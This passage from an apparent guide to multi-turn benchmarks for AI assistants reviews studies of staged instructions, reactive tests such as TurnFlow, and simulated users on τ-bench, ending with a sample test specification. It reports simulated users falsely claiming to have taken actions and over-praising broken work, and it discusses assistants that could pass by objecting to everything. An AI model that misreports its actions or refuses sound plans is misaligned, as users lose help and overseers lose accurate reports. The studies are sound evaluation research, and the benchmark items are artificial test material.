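*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) measured this second problem using scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own conversation with a simulated user. When the failing model received the user messages from the passing model's conversation, 45.8% of its failures became passes. When it received the whole conversation and wrote only the last reply, 62.5% became passes. Giving the passing model the user messages from the failing model's conversation turned 54.2% of its passes into failures, and giving it the whole conversation turned 60.4%. Chance explains little of this, because reusing a model's own earlier conversation changed at most 3.6% of results.

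Fixed tests also go out of date. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked at a 2024 test of whether models give up a correct answer when a user wrongly challenges it. Models released within a year of the test had near-perfect scores, but a program that adapted its messages to each model still found failures. The program searches for failures, so its results don't show how often they occur in normal use.

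### Releasing a task in pieces

The best-known staged test comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards", or pieces. One mathematics problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. It becomes five pieces:

1. How long will it take before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
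2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The right answer is five hours, since Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour. A model that answers after the fourth piece will give three hours and then have to revise its answer when a later piece adds the melting.

A valid set of pieces must keep all the necessary information, state the goal in the first piece, make sense whatever order the other pieces come in, divide the task as finely as possible and change the original wording as little as possible. A language model proposed the pieces, and Laban and colleagues reviewed every set by hand, which took about three hours per 100 instructions.

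Splitting a task can lose information or make the wording harder to follow. To check for this, Laban and colleagues gave the model all the pieces at once, as a list in a single message. They ran each instruction ten times in its original form, ten times as a list, and ten times as a list with every piece after the first shuffled. They kept the instruction only if the model's score on each list was at least 80% of its score on the original. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies the same 80% threshold to questions that models answer by retrieving documents.

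GPT-4o-mini played the user. It chose the piece that best fitted the tested model's last reply, reworded it slightly and revealed at most one piece per message. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. The test is therefore partly reactive, but the simulated user had no instructions to correct a wrong assumption.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on 600 instructions from six kinds of task, running each instruction ten times in each format. They simulated more than 200,000 conversations for about $5,000. Models scored 39% lower on average when they received the pieces one at a time than when they received the original instruction. With all the pieces in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the splitting itself explains little of the loss. The table shows the scores of GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the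 study.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces at once | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software functions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarizing documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Giving a model a task in pieces doesn't always hurt its performance. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document as well when they received two sentences at a time as when they received all of it. New sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. A builder should therefore choose tasks in which later details affect earlier work.

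### Aptitude and unreliability

A model's average score can fall because it can no longer do some tasks, or because it succeeds on them only some of the time. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues calculated three measures from the scores S₁ to S_N of N runs of the same instruction:

average performance = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

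They then averaged each measure over all instructions. The table adapts their example of ten instructions with ten runs each, where a success scores 100 and a failure scores 0.

| Results | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: nine instructions always succeed, one always fails | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| In pieces, case 1: six always succeed, four always fail | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| In pieces, case 2: nine succeed in six or seven runs, one always fails | 60 | 90 | 90 |

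The actual results were closer to case 2. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart. With the temperature set to zero, unreliability was still around 30 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

On pass/fail tasks, an instruction that succeeds in two to eight of ten runs has an unreliability of 100, so the average mostly reflects how many instructions had mixed results, not a separate skill called reliability. It still shows that a single run per instruction can be very misleading, and that the models could often solve a task in one run that they had failed in another.

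Models did worse when they answered early. On the code and mathematics tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model gave its first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. Early answers may have contained wrong assumptions that the model kept. But some instructions may both lead to early answers and be harder for other reasons, so this comparison doesn't prove that waiting helps.

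### Whether the splitting is realistic

People don't normally reveal one small fact per message. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that real users often return to or repeat information they have already given. A test that reveals information in the smallest possible pieces could therefore exaggerate the problem.

Laban and colleagues split each of 31 instructions into two pieces, then three, and so on up to eight. In the 2026 conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, GPT-4o's unreliability is 19 with the complete instruction, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. For GPT-4o-mini the figures are 32, 45 and 56. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces makes no major difference once there are at least two. Both models were clearly less reliable with two pieces than with the complete instruction, but GPT-4o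 became considerably less reliable as the number grew further.

They also acknowledge that all 31 instructions were complicated enough to split into eight pieces, while a typical instruction in their collection split into three to five. Half of a complicated instruction may leave out more information than half of a simple one does, so splitting a simple request across two messages might cause less trouble.

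Laban and colleagues believe their results underestimate the problem in real conversations, because their simulated user always supplies every detail in the end. In a study they cite, people who had to convey a complete instruction through chat did so only 34% of the time. The scoring was also generous, since the model got credit for its best answer at any point in the conversation. But a real customer who sees a wrong assumption may correct it immediately. Because these differences work in opposite directions, the 39% is best treated as the result of a stress test, as Laban and colleagues also call it.

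The simulated user can introduce errors too. In a manual inspection, Laban and colleagues found errors that put the model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of conversations. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), which uses the same method, reports that the simulated user sometimes changed a requirement or left out an important detail while rewording a piece. Giving all the pieces at once can't reveal these errors, because the rewording happens later. To catch them, the user's messages from each failed conversation were collected, and GPT-5 was asked whether together they contained enough information to solve the task. Tasks without enough information were left out for every method compared. As with faulty answer keys, a builder should check a sample of successes as well.

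### Intent mismatch and results from 2026

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models fail because they misunderstand what the user wants, not because they lack the ability to do the task. For example, a model makes an assumption, the user adds another detail without objecting, and the model takes this as approval.

They tested the idea on four of the original tasks, giving the pieces in a logical order so that a confusing order couldn't explain the results. GPT-5.2's reported score fell from 92.7% with complete instructions to 48.5% with the pieces, although its four scores with complete instructions average about 91%. They then added a "mediator", a model that read the conversation and rewrote it as one complete request for the assistant to answer. This raised the scores of the three models they tested by 20 to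 24 points. A system that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only about 3 points, so forgetting was probably not the main problem.

Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the information needed to understand the user. That doesn't fit this test, in which the user has revealed every piece by the end. The mediator's success suggests that most of the necessary information was there. But the mediator also hid the assistant's earlier answers from it. Removing those answers can help by itself, as the replay experiments described earlier showed, so it may account for part of the improvement.

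*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that misunderstanding is the whole explanation. When users replaced or withdrew earlier requests during a conversation, eight models fully solved fewer tasks than when they received the final request in one message. Telling the models exactly what the user finally wanted improved the results but did not close the gap.

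Anyone who adds changes of mind to a staged test also needs a version without them for comparison. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) uses matched conversations about the same task in which the user either keeps or revises the original intent. This separates the effect of the change from the effect of a longer conversation.

Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average loss had shrunk only from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost just 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In Liu and colleagues' version, GPT-5.2 lost nearly half its score, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the tasks and the details of the simulation. Builders can repeat the original test with the code from Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*.

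### How a reactive test works in TurnFlow

TurnFlow is a benchmark of 490 reactive tests that Chen and colleagues published in November 2026. They built and ran it in five steps:

1. **Select a dialogue.** They filtered public chat logs and assigned each selected dialogue to one of nine subjects, such as travel or finance, and one of five types of challenge.
2. **Write a scenario.** A language model turned the dialogue into a file with an opening message, facts and constraints that the assistant can't see at first, and an ordered list of aims. Each aim specifies what the user wants at that stage and which facts to reveal. The file also lists what the final reply must and must not contain.
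3. **Check the scenario.** Programs and a language model rejected scenarios with missing parts, trivial tasks, unsupported pass criteria or early hints about the answer. Chen and colleagues also judged replies from four models 15 times each, and discarded a scenario if any verdict changed.
4. **Hold the conversation.** One language model reads the assistant's latest reply and records, for example, whether it asked a question or broke a constraint. Fixed rules then decide whether the user should answer, correct the assistant, point out a contradiction or move to the next aim. A language model puts that decision into words.
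5. **Judge the final reply.** A language model extracts evidence, such as whether the reply contains a timeline. Program code then applies the pass rules to that evidence.

In one scenario, a beginner asks for help with an inventory tracker in Excel. In later messages, the user asks to add barcode scanning, a connection to the shop's payment system, instant updates across several locations, automatic ordering from suppliers and demand forecasts. Each addition sounds like a natural next step. Finally, the user asks for a timeline for building everything within a couple of months.

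By now the tracker has become a large business system, and the scenario requires the assistant to reject the timeline. The tested model's reply mentioned how complex the project had become but still produced a plan, so the model failed. It might have passed if the judge had been asked only whether the reply mentioned the complexity.

The rules in step 4 keep the simulated user from spoiling the test. Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of simulated user on 40 scenarios. A language model given the whole scenario and left to generate its own messages kept the test intact in 3 of the 40 conversations. One that followed a plan for each message did so in 14, and the rule-based user in 35. In one failure of the planned version, the user asked for a weekly schedule that included a 4:30 pm call but never mentioned leaving the office at 4:15 pm, so the assistant had no way to notice the conflict.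 The rule-based user still spoiled 5 conversations, so every run needs a check.

### What the TurnFlow results show

Nine models passed between 42.86% and 59.59% of the scenarios. The results varied much more between types of challenge:

| Challenge | Scenarios | Average pass rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of changing requirements | 100 | 92.0% | 87–96% |
| Noticing that a request has grown too large | 79 | 24.6% | 10–44% |
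| Satisfying several constraints at once | 100 | 57.4% | 49–79% |
| Putting a firm rule above a preference | 97 | 57.2% | 48–73% |
| Returning to an unresolved decision | 114 | 25.0% | 11–54% |

Chen and colleagues tested whether the conversation caused the failures by putting all the user's facts, constraints and final request into one prompt. They did this for scenarios that a model had consistently failed in conversation and, as a control, for scenarios it had consistently passed. These tests used the original scenarios and an earlier set of models.

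| Challenge | Failures that became passes | Passes that remained passes |
|---|---|---|
| Changing requirements | 81.2% | 91.0% |
| Growing request | 34.4% | 55.0% |
| Several constraints | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| Rule above preference | 54.7% | 73.0% |
| Unresolved decision | 1.6% | 13.6% |

With a single prompt in place of the conversation, half of the failures became passes overall. For changing requirements and several constraints, most failures disappeared and few new ones appeared, so the conversation probably caused the original failures. For unresolved decisions, only 1 of 64 failures became a pass, and 19 of 22 passes became failures. The single prompt was therefore no easier for the models in these cases, perhaps because it omits the assistant's earlier warnings about the plan. Running this control only on failures would miss the new failures, so a builder needs to run it on passes too.

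Reminders were not a general solution either. Chen and colleagues told models to keep track of the user's requirements, write summaries or check their final answers, but none of these raised the overall pass rate by more than 0.6 points. In one case, keeping track of requirements made things worse, because the model treated the user's general liking for home repairs as a firm rule and recommended replacing an electrical panel without an electrician.

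The simulated user's reactions did not change the average score much. On 200 matched tests, the pass rate was 36.5% with a reactive user and 35.0% with replayed messages. It rose to 43.5% when fixed templates stated each fact plainly. The advantage of the reactive format is that each model's replies affect what the user says next, which matters more for comparing individual models than for the overall average.

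### What the audit means for the scores

Three people reviewed each of 100 scenarios. By majority vote, 90 had plausible constraints, 93 had a final challenge that followed from the conversation, and 89 had valid pass criteria. Eighty-seven scenarios met all three standards.

If the full benchmark has the same share of faulty scenarios as the sample, about 64 of its 490 scenarios are faulty. The sample is small, so the number could plausibly be between 38 and 103. Kimi-K3, the highest-scoring model, passed 292 scenarios. Depending on how many of the 64 faulty scenarios it passed, its pass rate on the valid ones could be between about 54% and 69%. Both extremes are unlikely, but a difference of a few points between models means little. Kimi-K3 passed four more scenarios than the next model, which the paper calls ANTH-O-4.6.

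The repeated judging in step 3 doesn't solve this problem, because a verifier can apply a bad criterion the same way 15 times. Chen and colleagues revised and replaced some scenarios before publication, so the share of faulty ones may have changed. A builder with 490 scenarios could have people review all of them, starting with those that nearly every model fails.

### Whether the assistant should have refused

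The most debatable criteria are in the two types of challenge where the assistant often has to stop or redirect the user. In one scenario, a new graduate plans to find eight social-media clients in three months. A model warned that the numbers and workload might be unrealistic. The graduate later said they were about to visit the first shop and asked if there was anything else to consider. The model failed because it gave advice for the visit instead of returning to the unresolved problem.

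There is a good argument for this standard, because someone who asks for a final check before acting may have forgotten or misunderstood the warning, and practical advice can sound like approval. But the graduate had already heard the concern and is entitled to try anyway. Visiting one shop is also an easy way to find out whether the plan could work. In the spreadsheet example, a plan that began with a simple tracker and postponed everything else might be more useful than a refusal. What a beginner can build in two months also changes as software tools improve.

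Chen and colleagues say the correct responses are policies they wrote, not rules a program could verify independently. The choice of policy affects the ranking. Without these two types of challenge, Kimi-K3 drops from first place to seventh, passing 65.7% of the remaining 297 scenarios, while ANTH-O-4.6 passes 76.8%.

"Should have refused" is a fair standard if the conversation contains a fact that makes the plan impossible, such as a delivery that arrives after the customer leaves. If the problem is a matter of judgment, a better standard is whether the assistant states the conflict clearly before helping. The builder should ask several people with relevant experience which responses they would accept before showing them the models' replies. Each scenario also needs a counterpart in which the plan is sound and an objection counts as a failure, so that an assistant can't get a perfect score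 by objecting to everything.

### A test specification for the jacket exchange

The specification below turns the conversation that opened this section into a reactive test. Its format draws on TurnFlow, except that TurnFlow judges only the final reply, while this test also gives credit for a warning earlier in the conversation.

| Field | Entry for this test |
|---|---|
| Source | One failed conversation from the shop's log, rewritten without personal details |
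| Failure | The assistant books a delivery that arrives after the customer has left |
| Factors | A departure day mentioned in passing; a later change of size |
| What the assistant can see | The order, the exchange policy and a tool for checking stock and delivery dates. Today is Monday. A medium arrives on Wednesday and a large next Tuesday. The local store has a large for collection from Wednesday. |
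| Opening message | The customer asks to exchange a small jacket for a medium |
| Hidden facts | She leaves on Friday and needs the jacket for the trip. She can visit the store. |
| Stage 1 | Mention the trip and the departure day once |
| Stage 2 | Ask about washing, then about using a gift card |
| Stage 3 | Change the size to large and ask the assistant to send it |
| Rules for the simulated user, in order | 1. If the assistant asks about a hidden fact, answer truthfully. 2. If it says that the large will arrive too late, choose store collection and finish. 3. If it gets the order wrong, correct it once. 4. Otherwise, move to the next stage. |
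| Required | The assistant says that the large will arrive after Friday before it books a delivery |
| Forbidden | Booking home delivery of the large without that warning; claiming that it will arrive by Friday |
| Pass rule | The required statement is present and neither forbidden action occurs |
| End of conversation | The assistant books an exchange, the customer chooses collection, or the conversation reaches 12 customer messages |
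| Invalid run | The simulated user leaves out the departure day, repeats it without being asked, or points out the delay itself |
| Runs | 20 valid runs of each version for a first comparison |
| Record | Full transcripts, the exact models and prompts for the simulated user and verifier, and all settings |
| Human review | Two people check the facts, rules and pass criteria before the first run |

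Three other versions help explain a failure. In the first, the customer gives all the facts and the final request in one message. In the second, she repeats the departure day when she asks for the large. In the third, she keeps the medium, which arrives in time, so the assistant should book it without objecting.

Suppose an assistant passes 19 of 20 runs with the single message, 18 with the repeated departure day and 20 with the medium size, but only 7 in the main test. It can evidently compare the dates and doesn't object to every delivery. It probably fails to connect the new size with the departure day mentioned earlier in the conversation. If it also failed with the single message, the builder would first look for a simpler cause, such as misreading the delivery dates.

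Invalid runs don't count as passes or failures, but the builder should report how many there were for each assistant. If the simulated user invalidates 2 runs with one assistant and 15 with another, the remaining runs may no longer allow a fair comparison.

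## Checking simulated users against people

The rules in the jacket test stop the simulated customer from giving away the answer, but they don't make it behave like a real customer. If real customers are vaguer, less patient or more easily confused, the test will give the wrong pass rate. The most direct check is to have people try the same tasks with the same assistant. Two research teams did this in 2026, both using the τ-bench benchmark.

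### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (2024) tests customer-service agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The agent has a company policy, a database of orders or flights, and tools for looking up and changing records. The simulated user has instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the user is instructed to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for a compatible model, or just the thermostat if there is no suitable keyboard.

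When the conversation ends, a program passes the agent only if the database matches the one final state it accepts as correct and the agent's messages contain any facts the customer asked for, such as the size of a refund. Researchers can replace the simulated user with a person and leave everything else unchanged.

### Agents did better with simulators than with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The same agent then attempted the tasks with 31 simulators.

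The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, and the highest was 77.8%. With 495 conversations on each side, the 14.2-point difference has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though 77.8% is the highest of many results.

Part of the reason is that simulators make the agent's job easier. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and ZIP code. The person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", later wasn't sure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in complete sentences and finished in three.

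Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found a similar difference in planning tasks, such as organizing a trip. Their 146 participants mostly worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start. (Choosing gifts was an exception.)

The people in τ-bench may also have been easier to serve than real customers. They were playing a role, and GPT-5 screened out conversations in which they seemed to make too little effort or ignore the instructions. It also rejected six of the 40 conversations that one of the researchers considered acceptable.

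### Measuring how closely a simulator resembles people

Zhou and colleagues measured four kinds of behaviour:

- **Communication style**, such as politeness and the length of messages.
- **Information**, meaning how much the user reveals and how early.
- **Clarification**, such as expressions of doubt, questions and objections.
- **Reaction to errors**, such as frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

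For each feature, they compare the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, a similarity of about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, a similarity of about 7. The score for each kind of behaviour is the average of its features' similarity scores.

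The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores. Four measure behaviour, one measures how well the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's, and one measures calibration by comparing success rates at different levels of difficulty.

| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Calibration | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
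| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 86.0 | 62.0 |

The first row compares groups of participants with one another, so it gives a realistic upper limit for the simulators. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, although its style was very different from people's. Outside the GPT family, models that were stronger overall were not reliably better simulators.

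Simulated users can score high on the index and still behave differently from people. The index compares averages, so a mix of very polite and very rude simulated users could match a group of moderately polite people. Its measure of reactions to errors also counts frustrated words anywhere in the conversation, even if the agent hadn't just made a mistake.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, tested such measures by planting ten faults in simulated users. For example, one fault made the user accept broken work, and another made it favour a particular agent. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten, and three other sets of measures each detected five or six. The team's own measures detected all ten, but the team also designed the faults, so other faults would be a fairer test.

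### People and the automatic check disagree about success

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failed, and reported failure or only partial success in 33% of those it had marked as passed. They were therefore about equally likely to report success whether the program had passed or failed the agent.

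Both the customer's verdict and the program's can be wrong. A customer can't see the database and may not notice that the agent exchanged the wrong lamp. The program accepts only one final state, even when another would suit the customer equally well. It also passes agents that correctly refuse a request. When participants said that a policy had prevented the task and that the agent had explained this clearly, the program had passed the agent in 81% of cases.

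The 63.6% and 77.8% figures therefore measure how often the agent met the program's conditions, not how often customers were satisfied. Simulated ratings can't reliably measure satisfaction either, because GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%.

### Calibration across easy and hard tasks

Seshadri and colleagues first changed only the model that played the user on the 115 retail tasks. Their GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who reported a 9-point gain for a new agent would need to show that the simulator hadn't changed.

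They then compared simulated users with people on 18 tasks, three from each of six levels of difficulty. Their calibration error is the average gap between the two success rates:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. Suppose there are three levels with equal numbers of conversations:

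| Difficulty | Simulated users | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Medium | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Hard | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Average | 53.3% | 53.3% | 13.3 points |

The overall success rates are identical, but the calibration error is 13.3 points because, in the formula, an overestimate on easy tasks doesn't cancel an underestimate on hard ones.

Both comparisons used the same simulated results, in which the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time on average. With real users, it succeeded 50.6% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The calibration error was 11.7 points for the Standard American English group, where errors at different levels almost cancelled out. It was 20.3 points for the AAVE group, and about half of that came from overestimating the agent's average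 success rate.

Some calibration error is unavoidable, because chance differences at each level add to the total instead of cancelling out. Zhou and colleagues found an error of 8.1 points when they compared groups of people with one another. GPT-4o's error was 9.6, so by this measure it matched people nearly as well as another group of people did, despite its very different style. A benchmark builder should split the human participants into random halves, calculate the error between the halves, and report it next to the simulator's error.

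### Whether simulators understate success on hard tasks

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users understate success on the hardest tasks, where the agent succeeded 0% of the time with simulated users and 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users overstate success, but much of the difference comes from how each team defined difficulty.

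Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with a simulated user and used the number of successes as its difficulty level. The hardest tasks were those that failed all five times, so people could only do as well or better. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵), so some of the hardest tasks would probably have succeeded if rerun with the same simulator. The same problem affects the easiest tasks, which succeeded all five times, so people could only do as well or worse.

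Chance probably doesn't fully explain this, because five attempts at a task with a true success rate of 30.8% would all fail only about 16% of the time. A simulator may also misread some instructions in the same way every time, whereas people make different mistakes. The simulated patients in the medical study by Bean and colleagues were similarly uniform.

Averaged over all 18 tasks, success was 50.0% with simulated users and 45.2% with people in the United States, so both studies found that simulated users overstate success overall. Simulated users can still understate success on a few tasks where they keep failing.

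Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by defining a task's difficulty as its average success rate across all simulators. A builder with only one simulator can use one set of runs to sort tasks by difficulty and another set to measure calibration.

### Whether the simulator follows its instructions

A simulated user can also invalidate a test by departing from its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measures such departures separately from realism. It tests seven simulators on 375 tasks from newer versions of the τ-bench family, with GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on the simulator.

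For each task, a language model wrote four to eight criteria based on the simulated user's instructions. A conversation passed only if the simulated user met every applicable criterion. The simulated user violated at least one criterion in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

The most common violation was giving information too early. The instructions told the simulated users to wait until the agent asked, but one opened a conversation with its name and phone number. Such disclosures had little effect on the agent's success rate, which was 4.3 points lower on average when they occurred. But they changed what the test measured, since the agent had less to find out and so made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations.

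Abandoning or changing the goal was much less common, but it lowered the agent's success rate by 51.5 points. In another type of violation, a simulated user said it was turning off a phone's airplane mode but never used the tool to do so. A builder who looks only at the agent's score would blame the agent for some of these failures and overlook the early disclosures.

The 24.4% figure depends on the judgment of a language model that also wrote the criteria. Jain and Sandhu checked the model's judgments against records of which tools the simulated users had used in the telecom tasks. The user had failed to take a required action in 54 conversations, but the model passed 23 of them on every criterion. Builders should therefore use logs and programs to check actions wherever they can, and use language-model judges only for what the user says.

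A simulator that follows its instructions perfectly may still behave unlike people, who sometimes volunteer information or change their minds. This also applies to rule-based simulated users, such as those in TurnFlow.

### Models trained to imitate users

Most simulators are assistants prompted to act like a user. Naous and colleagues instead trained a model, UserLM-8B, to predict what users wrote next in WildChat conversations. They gave it a general summary of what each user wanted and taught it when to end a conversation.

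A detector of machine-written text gave UserLM-8B's messages an average 80% probability of being human-written, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. In coding and mathematics tasks, GPT-4o scored 57.4% as the assistant when UserLM-8B played the user, compared with 74.6% when GPT-4o played both roles. Naous and colleagues interpret the lower score as a more realistic estimate of its performance.

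But a simulator can lower an assistant's score by making mistakes. UserLM-8B was far more likely than GPT-4o to add demands that weren't in the original task, such as a new name for a function or a ban on certain built-in commands. If a program tests the answer against the original task, an assistant that follows the new demand may fail. Real users also add demands, but no people attempted these tasks, so nobody knows whether 57.4% or 74.6% is closer to the human result.

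On τ-bench, agents did worse with UserLM-8B and three other specialized models as simulated users than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated role-playing instructions. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared simulators with 483 of the same human conversations, in which the agent's success rate was 61%. With UserLM-8B simulating the user, the rate differed by 39 points, so it must have been about 22%. The share of failures caused by the user differed by 54 points. In Zhou and colleagues' setup, the same model's calibration error was only 14 points, and the difference in overall success can't be larger than that. The surrounding prompts and software evidently matter as much as the model.

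Kantharuban and Mueller also tested methods that give a simulator a persona, meaning a description of how a particular user behaves. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the simulator, one such method had the highest score for natural behaviour but missed the human success rate by 34 points, compared with 21 for the same model without a persona. The persona method had an advantage on the naturalness score because its developers had improved the method using the same list of behaviours that the score is based on. Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, CUE, reduced the error to 12 points with this model, but with another model it did worse than using no persona.

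An agent may succeed as often with simulated users as with people but fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones, where the user was more often the cause. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might work on the agent's tool use when customers need the agent to ask clearer questions.

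### An attempt to fix a simulator by prompting

Zhou and colleagues tried using a prompt to keep a simulated user from being too polite and revealing too much. On 50 tasks, they instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, object, and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
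| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | – | 18 points | 29 points |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt made the simulator less polite and slower to reveal information, as intended. But the simulator also expressed doubt too often, and it showed emotion less often even though the prompt asked for frustration. The overall index fell and the calibration error grew. Zhou and colleagues point out that this small experiment doesn't prove that prompting can't work.

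Seshadri and colleagues tried a simpler instruction to limit politeness, which reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a typical name and city from a participant's country reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants but increased it by 8.6 for Kenyan participants. A builder who adjusts a prompt until the simulated user matches one group of people should test it against other groups before using it.

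### Whether simulators rank agents correctly

A benchmark can give inflated scores and still identify the best agent. If simulators raised every agent's success rate by 14 points, the ranking would be unchanged. The two τ-bench studies can't show whether simulators preserve the ranking, because each tested people with only one agent.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared rankings of nine agents based on simulated and real users. They had six simulators replay 351 real sessions in which people had used an agent to make things such as web apps and games. For the human ranking, a language model labelled users' reactions as satisfied or dissatisfied in about 1,000 other sessions per agent.

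The comparison used Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Nine agents make 36 pairs, so the best simulator's score of 0.67 means it put 30 pairs in the right order and 6 in the wrong one. Another simulator was more faithful to the original users' behaviour and goals but scored only 0.44, with 26 pairs right and 10 wrong. With only nine agents, the difference between the two simulators is uncertain, but resembling people more closely didn't guarantee a better ranking.

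Simulated users need to be checked against people partly because a simulated user can sound realistic but may not notice whether the work is good. In one replay, the user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent made the image files, while another only wrote prompts that the user could paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

The trained simulator from *MIMESIS* (2026) had the lowest overall score of the six, but agents trained with it outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 on nine unfamiliar simulated users. A simulator may therefore be useful for training agents but unsuitable for ranking them, although people would have to test the trained agents to confirm the benefit.

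Agreement between simulators is also weaker evidence than agreement with people, because simulators can share the same errors. In *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional support, two simulators each favoured the model they were built on. With those two models excluded, the simulators' rankings correlated at 0.93 with each other, but only 0.82 and 0.70 with a human ranking.

### A procedure for trusting the ranking

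1. **Check the simulators first.** Run each one on a sample of tasks and confirm that it keeps to its goal, reveals facts when it should and actually takes the actions it reports. Give it some plainly broken results to see whether it objects.
2. **Use several simulators.** Test every agent with at least three, from different model families, and report each result separately. If an agent and a simulator use the same model, leave that pairing out of the comparison.
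3. **Choose tasks for people.** Include easy, medium and hard tasks, with difficulty set by separate runs. Recruit people from each group that will use the system. Groups can differ in behaviour as well as language. For example, *UserArena* (2026) groups shoppers by their past activity, how readily they buy and the range of products they look at.
4. **Test people with every agent in the ranking.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%, the builder needs about 350 independent conversations per agent. If that is too expensive, the builder can test only the agents whose order matters most and make no claim about the others.
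5. **Write down the condition before seeing the human results.** A reasonable one is to rank one agent above another only if all the simulators agree on the order, people give the same order with a difference larger than its margin of error, and no user group shows a clear reversal.

Suppose a shop compares three agents and has people hold 400 conversations with each:

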